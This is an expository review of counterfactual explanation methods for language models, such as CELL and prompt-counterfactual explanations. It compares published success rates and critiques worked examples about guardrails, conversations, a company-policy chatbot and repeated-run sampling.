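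Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets. They asked a model to answer a question or classify a text, then to revise the text so that its answer would change to a different one they specified. They then gave the model the revised text and checked whether it gave that answer.

The models nearly always failed this test on school mathematics. In one case, Llama 3.1 70B correctly calculated that a box of sweets weighed 16 pounds. The researchers asked it to change the problem so that the answer would be 25, and it raised the first weight from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the new problem is 22, but the model answered 26.

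Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, used much the same three steps with ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The two tasks, each with two possible answers, were deciding whether a film review is positive and whether one statement follows from another. They counted an edit as successful if the model's answer changed.

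Both groups tested Llama 3.1 8B, the model that writes the prompts for CELL's baseline. The table gives its success rates with the simplest instructions, next to those of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model (version 3.3 in the first study, 3.1 in the second).

| Researchers | Task | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dehghanighobadi and colleagues | Yes-or-no decisions about a person | 33% | 90% |
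| Dehghanighobadi and colleagues | Predicting a person's income bracket | 6% | 67% |
| Dehghanighobadi and colleagues | Sentiment of financial tweets | 65% | 88% |
| Dehghanighobadi and colleagues | Sentiment of film reviews | 42% | 94% |
| Dehghanighobadi and colleagues | Whether one sentence follows from another | 61% | 87% |
| Dehghanighobadi and colleagues | School mathematics | 4% | 13% |
| Kalyvas and colleagues | Sentiment of film reviews | 80% | 82% |
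| Kalyvas and colleagues | Whether one statement follows from another | 65% | 87% |

The larger model does better on every task, often by a wide margin. Across all their models and prompts, Kalyvas and colleagues estimate that the success rate rises by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Luss and colleagues therefore chose a rather weak model to generate the text for their baseline. The baseline would probably have found more contradictions with the 70-billion-parameter model, which they already had running.

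The wording of the request also matters, so one trial of a single instruction is a poor guide to what prompting can do. On film reviews, the same 8-billion-parameter model succeeded 42% of the time in one study and 80% in the other, with different reviews and different instructions. When Kalyvas and colleagues left the model's first answer in the conversation while it wrote the edit, its success rate on reviews rose to 96.5%, but its rate on the other task fell slightly, to 61%.

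CELL might still have the advantage of making smaller edits. When Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in reversing the sentiment of a film review, its revision differed from the original by an average of 80% on the edit measure that Dehghanighobadi and colleagues used. The 70-billion-parameter model's revisions differed by 42%. Many of these reviews were single sentences, so changing a few words produced a large percentage. On longer reviews, Kalyvas and colleagues found much smaller changes, about 12% for Llama 3.1 70B. Larger models can therefore make fairly small edits without a search, at least when changing a positive review into a negative one.

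It is uncertain how far these results carry over to CELL's setting. Both groups worked with tasks whose answer is a single number or one of a fixed set of labels, and both name this as a limitation. A model has a specific target when it must change "positive" to "negative", but not when it must reverse its own three-sentence answer to a moral question. This may be why CELL's baseline succeeded with fewer than one prompt in six. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues left out open-ended tasks because it is hard to judge automatically whether an edit has worked, and CELL's scoring functions are one attempt to solve that problem.

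The closest evidence on open-ended text concerns attribution. Monteiro Paes and colleagues report that MExGen's scores were more faithful than the explanations that language models gave of their own summaries, so a systematic method can still do better than asking a model to explain itself. Luss and colleagues could test whether the same holds for contrastive prompts, using the components they already have. They could give a larger model the same number of calls as CELL and, after each attempt, tell it the new answer and its score.

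## What the worked examples show

Flip rates summarise hundreds of searches, but a user reads one contrast at a time. How much each contrast explains depends on whether the edit kept the user's request intact or, as some edits do, turned it into a different one.

### Edits to a question

In an example from the introduction to the February 2025 version of *CELL your Model*, the prompt is a question about the worst part of the model's job. CELL changes "worst" to "most important", and the model's answer changes enough to count as a contrast. Luss and colleagues attribute the difference to guardrails, the measures developers take to keep a model from giving certain kinds of answer.

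The contrast is consistent with guardrails, but a model without them would probably also give different answers about the worst part of its job and the most important part, as a nurse would. Someone with only black-box access could test the guardrails explanation by asking the model about the worst part of a nurse's job. If its answers were blunt about nursing and guarded only about its own work, guardrails would be a more likely explanation.

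The 2024 versions of *CELL your Model* begin with two other questions, both put to Llama 2 13B. The first asks what tips poor people can give rich people to keep them from going broke. The model recommends that the wealthy live below their means, diversify their investments and think long term. CELL changes the question to ask what tips poor people can share with "other people", and the model recommends putting needs before wants, making a budget and building an emergency fund. The NLI model scored the two answers as contradictory, although anyone could follow both.

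The second question is which person from history the model would "kill and save". The model names Adolf Hitler as the person to kill and no one to save. CELL replaces "could kill" with "could go back", which leaves only the saving, and the model chooses a great-grandmother who died in its childhood. These answers are compatible too, and the original question called for both. The contrast is still mildly informative, because it suggests that the word "kill" led the model to answer only half of the question.

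### Edits to a conversation

CELL can also edit only the assistant's earlier turns in a conversation. Luss and colleagues did this to study conversational degradation, in which a chatbot's replies can get worse during longer exchanges. CELL searches for an edit that makes the assistant's next reply better or worse on a chosen score.

The scores are based on a 2024 paper led by Miehling, which groups maxims for good conversation under six headings: quantity, quality, relevance, manner, benevolence and transparency. The first four come from the philosopher Paul Grice. Each heading covers several submaxims, with helpfulness under relevance and harm under benevolence. Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, grades the replies using a rubric for each submaxim and some hand-written examples.

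In one conversation, a user writes that a roommate is having a mental breakdown and asks what to do. The assistant asks, "Are they harming themselves or others?", and the user answers, "Yes. It's very serious." The model replies, "Call emergency services immediately." CELL changes the assistant's question to "Are they talking about themselves or someone else?" The model now suggests offering support, encouraging the roommate to get professional help, and mentioning a crisis hotline, and the harm score rises.

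Luss and colleagues attribute the urgency to the statement that the roommate was harming themself. Nobody in the conversation quite says that, since the user's "Yes" could refer to harm to others. The edit also changes the meaning of "Yes", which originally confirms that someone is in danger but becomes an odd reply to an either-or question when nobody has mentioned danger. The second reply suits that milder situation fairly well, and would be bad advice only in the original one.

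The example does support the narrower inference that the assistant's question about harm affected how urgently the model treated the situation. The only other change to the prompt, from "others" to "someone else", presumably made no difference. Finding out whether the model responded to the danger or only to the word "harming" would require another edit. If the assistant had asked "Are they safe?" and the user had answered "No", a model responding to the danger should still recommend the emergency services.

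In a second conversation, CELL's edit comes closer to leaving the request unchanged. A user wants to learn how to carve a pumpkin, the assistant asks whether they want to make a funny jack-o'-lantern, and the user says "Sure!" The model gives a step-by-step guide. CELL changes the assistant's remark to "That's pretty funny. You're going to call this a lesson?" The new guide tells the user to get a pumpkin and a knife and carve the pumpkin, and ends with "Easy peasy!" The user wanted the same thing in both versions, so a full guide would have suited both. One flippant turn from the assistant seems able to lead to another, which a developer would want to know. But CELL replaced six words, and someone using it can't tell which of them mattered.

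The instructions also matter in judging whether the second guide is worse. Mixtral rated it as less helpful, but it followed the instructions better. Luss and colleagues told the model to use at most 50 words and to be as concise as possible. The first guide runs to nearly 50 words, even with part of its fourth step left out of the printed text, and the second has 23.

### A consistency test for a company chatbot

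The 2024 versions also use CELL for red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Luss and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on data based on the business conduct guidelines of a public company, which they call ABC. They then had CELL edit test questions, three words at a time, until the model's answer contradicted its answer to the original question. An employee might still ask a lightly edited question, so a contradictory answer might be an error.

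One question is whether an employee may consult for a competitor of ABC with prior approval from senior management and ABC's lawyers. The chatbot answers no. CELL replaces "is a competitor" with "is not part", so the question is now about a company that is not part of ABC. It also changes who must approve, from senior management and the lawyers to the general counsel alone. The chatbot now answers yes, provided that the employee gets this approval and accepts no money or other benefits.

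Luss and colleagues call the second answer incorrect, and suggest that it could lead a team to look in the training data for cases where an employee was allowed to consult. But both answers could be right, because a company might forbid its staff to advise competitors and still let them give unpaid advice to other firms. The answers are in some tension, since competitors are also outside ABC, and an employee who took the second answer literally might think it covered them. We would need to check the guidelines to know whether the second answer is wrong.

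A stricter consistency test would reword the question without changing its meaning, for example by replacing "competitor" with "rival". If the answer then changed from no to yes, one of the two answers would have to be wrong, regardless of the guidelines. CELL's infiller might produce such a word, but the contradiction score steers the search toward edits that change the meaning, because those are more likely to reverse the answer.

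Another example shows a more obvious fault. The original question is whom an outside company should contact about compliance when importing ABC's products, and the chatbot names the Import Compliance Office. After five replacements, the question is about a company that "uses XYZ", and the chatbot refers the user to the Export Regulation Office for help with antiboycott rules, although neither question mentions boycotts. This is a useful find for a tester, but the fault is clear from the second answer alone, so comparing it with the first adds nothing.

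The February 2025 version of *CELL your Model* leaves out the chatbot test and keeps the conversations.

### CELL in IBM's toolkit

CELL is available in ICX360, the open-source toolkit that Wei and colleagues described in November 2025. The toolkit has separate classes for the two searches, CELL and mCELL, and two infillers, based on BART and T5. Users can choose among four scorers: preference, contradiction, BLEU and entailment. Luss wrote most of the CELL code, with contributions from Miehling. Wei and colleagues thank Dhurandhar, who is not an author of the toolkit, for testing it.

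The toolkit has no scorer for conversations. Wei and colleagues mention a possible future feature, explanations based on parts of the context that the user chooses, which might help with conversations. For now, repeating the roommate example would require some programming.

IBM's *CELL Quick Start* gives the settings for the New York example, in which the answer changed from "Airline" to "$1,099". The model being explained is Flan-T5-large, a small model from Google, and the threshold is 0.5. m-CELL finds the same edit in seven calls, one for each piece of the question, while CELL takes ten. CELL's output also lists a change from "to Los" to "to Los", where the infiller put the original words back.

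IBM writes, in line with the scorer's result, that the new answer "would contradict" the first. But a traveller can go by air and pay $1,099 for the ticket, so both answers can be true. The same goes for most of the pairs above that came from a search for contradictions. Only the two answers about consulting come close to contradicting each other, even though the developers chose which examples to publish. In the 2025 tests, a language-model judge found contradictions in at least three-quarters of CELL's answers. If it applied the label as loosely as these scorers did, many of those answers may also be compatible with the originals.

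The preference score has a similar weakness. In IBM's longer tutorial, *CELL for Natural Language Generation*, the prompt asks for the most popular activities for elementary school children, and Flan-T5-large answers "play dough". CELL changes "popular activities" to "important foods", and the model answers "a balanced diet". The preference score falls, as one would expect for an answer about food to a question about activities.

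With IBM's larger Granite model, however, the score rises. Granite first lists playing, reading, drawing, sports and educational games. When CELL changes "activities" to "books", Granite lists *Harry Potter* and other titles. The scorer rates these titles higher as an answer to the original question about activities, although the first list plainly answers it better. IBM acknowledges that the edit makes "a different inquiry" but doesn't treat this as a problem.

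### Whose contrast is it?

When asked why he robbed banks, Willie Sutton is said to have answered that banks were where the money was. The questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed banks instead of earning an honest living. Sutton's answer was true, but it explained why he robbed banks instead of other places.

CELL can make the same mistake, because the user chooses the score but the search determines the contrast. A traveller who asks why the model recommended an airline probably wants to know why it didn't recommend the train. The explanation "because you asked for a way and not a price" is true, but the traveller already knew that.

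One remedy is to use a scoring function that requires the new answer to be a sensible reply to the original question as well as different from the first answer. The optimisation problem allows this, because the scoring function may take both prompts and both answers into account. "$1,099" would fail this test and "Train" would pass. CELL could also let the user mark words it may not edit, much as it leaves the user's turns unchanged in the conversation examples. In the New York question, protecting "best way" would force the search to try other changes, such as a different destination.

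### One answer or many

Even an edit that keeps the question intact can mislead if the second answer came about by chance. A search makes this more likely, since it tries many edits and keeps one that worked. Suppose a model gives an unusual answer 5% of the time, and no edit affects this. A search that makes 13 calls, about the average for the budgeted search with the preference score, would still get the unusual answer at least once with probability

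1 − 0.95¹³ ≈ 0.49

CELL would then present an edit that had no effect as the explanation.

IBM's tutorials fix the random seed so that anyone who repeats a run gets the same result, but this doesn't show that either answer is typical. Turning the randomness off removes chance differences between runs. However, a model that is almost undecided between yes and no will then always give the same answer to the same prompt, and an irrelevant edit may be enough to change that answer.

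Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, deal with this by explaining how a model usually answers a prompt. They run each prompt many times, use a classifier to score every output for some characteristic, such as toxicity, and combine the scores into one number. An explanation is a set of words or sentences whose removal brings that number below a threshold. The set must also be irreducible, meaning that no smaller part of it would be enough.

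In their introductory example, Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar asked GPT-2 100 times for "a horrible short story about a dog". Most of the stories had negative sentiment, but some were positive. Without the word "horrible", the average sentiment rose above zero, although many of the stories were still negative. Comparing just one story from each prompt could therefore have shown sentiment either rising or falling, so the method supports a claim about the average but provides little information about any one story.

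Their algorithm, PCE-1, first checks that the original prompt shows the characteristic strongly enough to need explaining. It then masks each word or sentence in turn with underscores, generates a new batch of outputs and scores them. If masking a single piece brings the score below the threshold, that piece counts as an explanation. PCE-1 then tests combinations of the remaining pieces, smallest first, and skips any that contain an explanation it has already found. It stops after finding five explanations or after 60 seconds.

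Goethals and colleagues tried this on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B, in three case studies. In the study of political leaning, the models wrote news articles from headlines, and a classifier labelled each article as left, centre or right. The researchers kept headlines that led to right-leaning articles in most runs, and call that choice of direction arbitrary. The other two studies looked for the parts of a prompt that led to toxic output and to a particular sentiment. The last two columns give the averages for Llama and OLMo, in that order.

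| Case study | Pieces removed | Combined score | Runs per prompt | Explanations found | Pieces per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political leaning | Words | Share of right-leaning articles | 10 | 3.06 / 4.77 | 1.12 / 1.04 |
| Toxicity | Words | Share of toxic outputs | 100 | 5.00 / 4.43 | 1.08 / 1.15 |
| Sentiment | Sentences | Average sentiment | 10 | 2.47 / 2.40 | 2.16 / 2.22 |

In the first two studies, removing one word was usually enough, and most prompts had several such words. CELL would have returned only one of them.

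Ten runs are not many, however. Suppose that 60% of the articles for a 12-word headline lean right whichever word is masked, and that the threshold is half. Each masked word has a 17% chance of falling below the threshold by luck, and the chance that at least one does is 89%. If 80% of the articles lean right, as for one headline in the study, the risk falls to about 7%. More runs would reduce it further, but the first stage for a 12-word prompt already takes 130 outputs with 10 runs per version and would take 1,300 with 100. CELL's worked examples were limited to 100 calls for the whole search.

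Masking can also change the question. A request for a story differs from a request for a horrible story, and Goethals and colleagues themselves call the explanation in the dog example unsurprising.

They write that, to their knowledge, they are the first to apply counterfactual explanations to full text outputs. Their review of earlier work does not mention CELL, which did so about a year and a half earlier. Their stronger claim to novelty is that they define an explanation by what happens over repeated runs.

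CELL could adopt the same safeguard with 40 more calls. After the search, it could run the original prompt and the contrastive prompt 20 times each. If answers to the two prompts contradict each other much more often than two answers to the same prompt do, the edit has probably made a difference. The runs would have to be new because the search selected the original pair for its high score.

With that check, "because" would mean specifically that changing these words changes how the model tends to answer. An experiment can support this causal claim about the prompt, but it would not establish what happens inside the model. The word "harming" might lead to urgent advice because the model represents the danger to the roommate, or because the word often appeared near emergency numbers in its training data. Further edits could make one account more plausible than the other, but observing the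 process directly would require access to the model's internals, which CELL is designed to work without.
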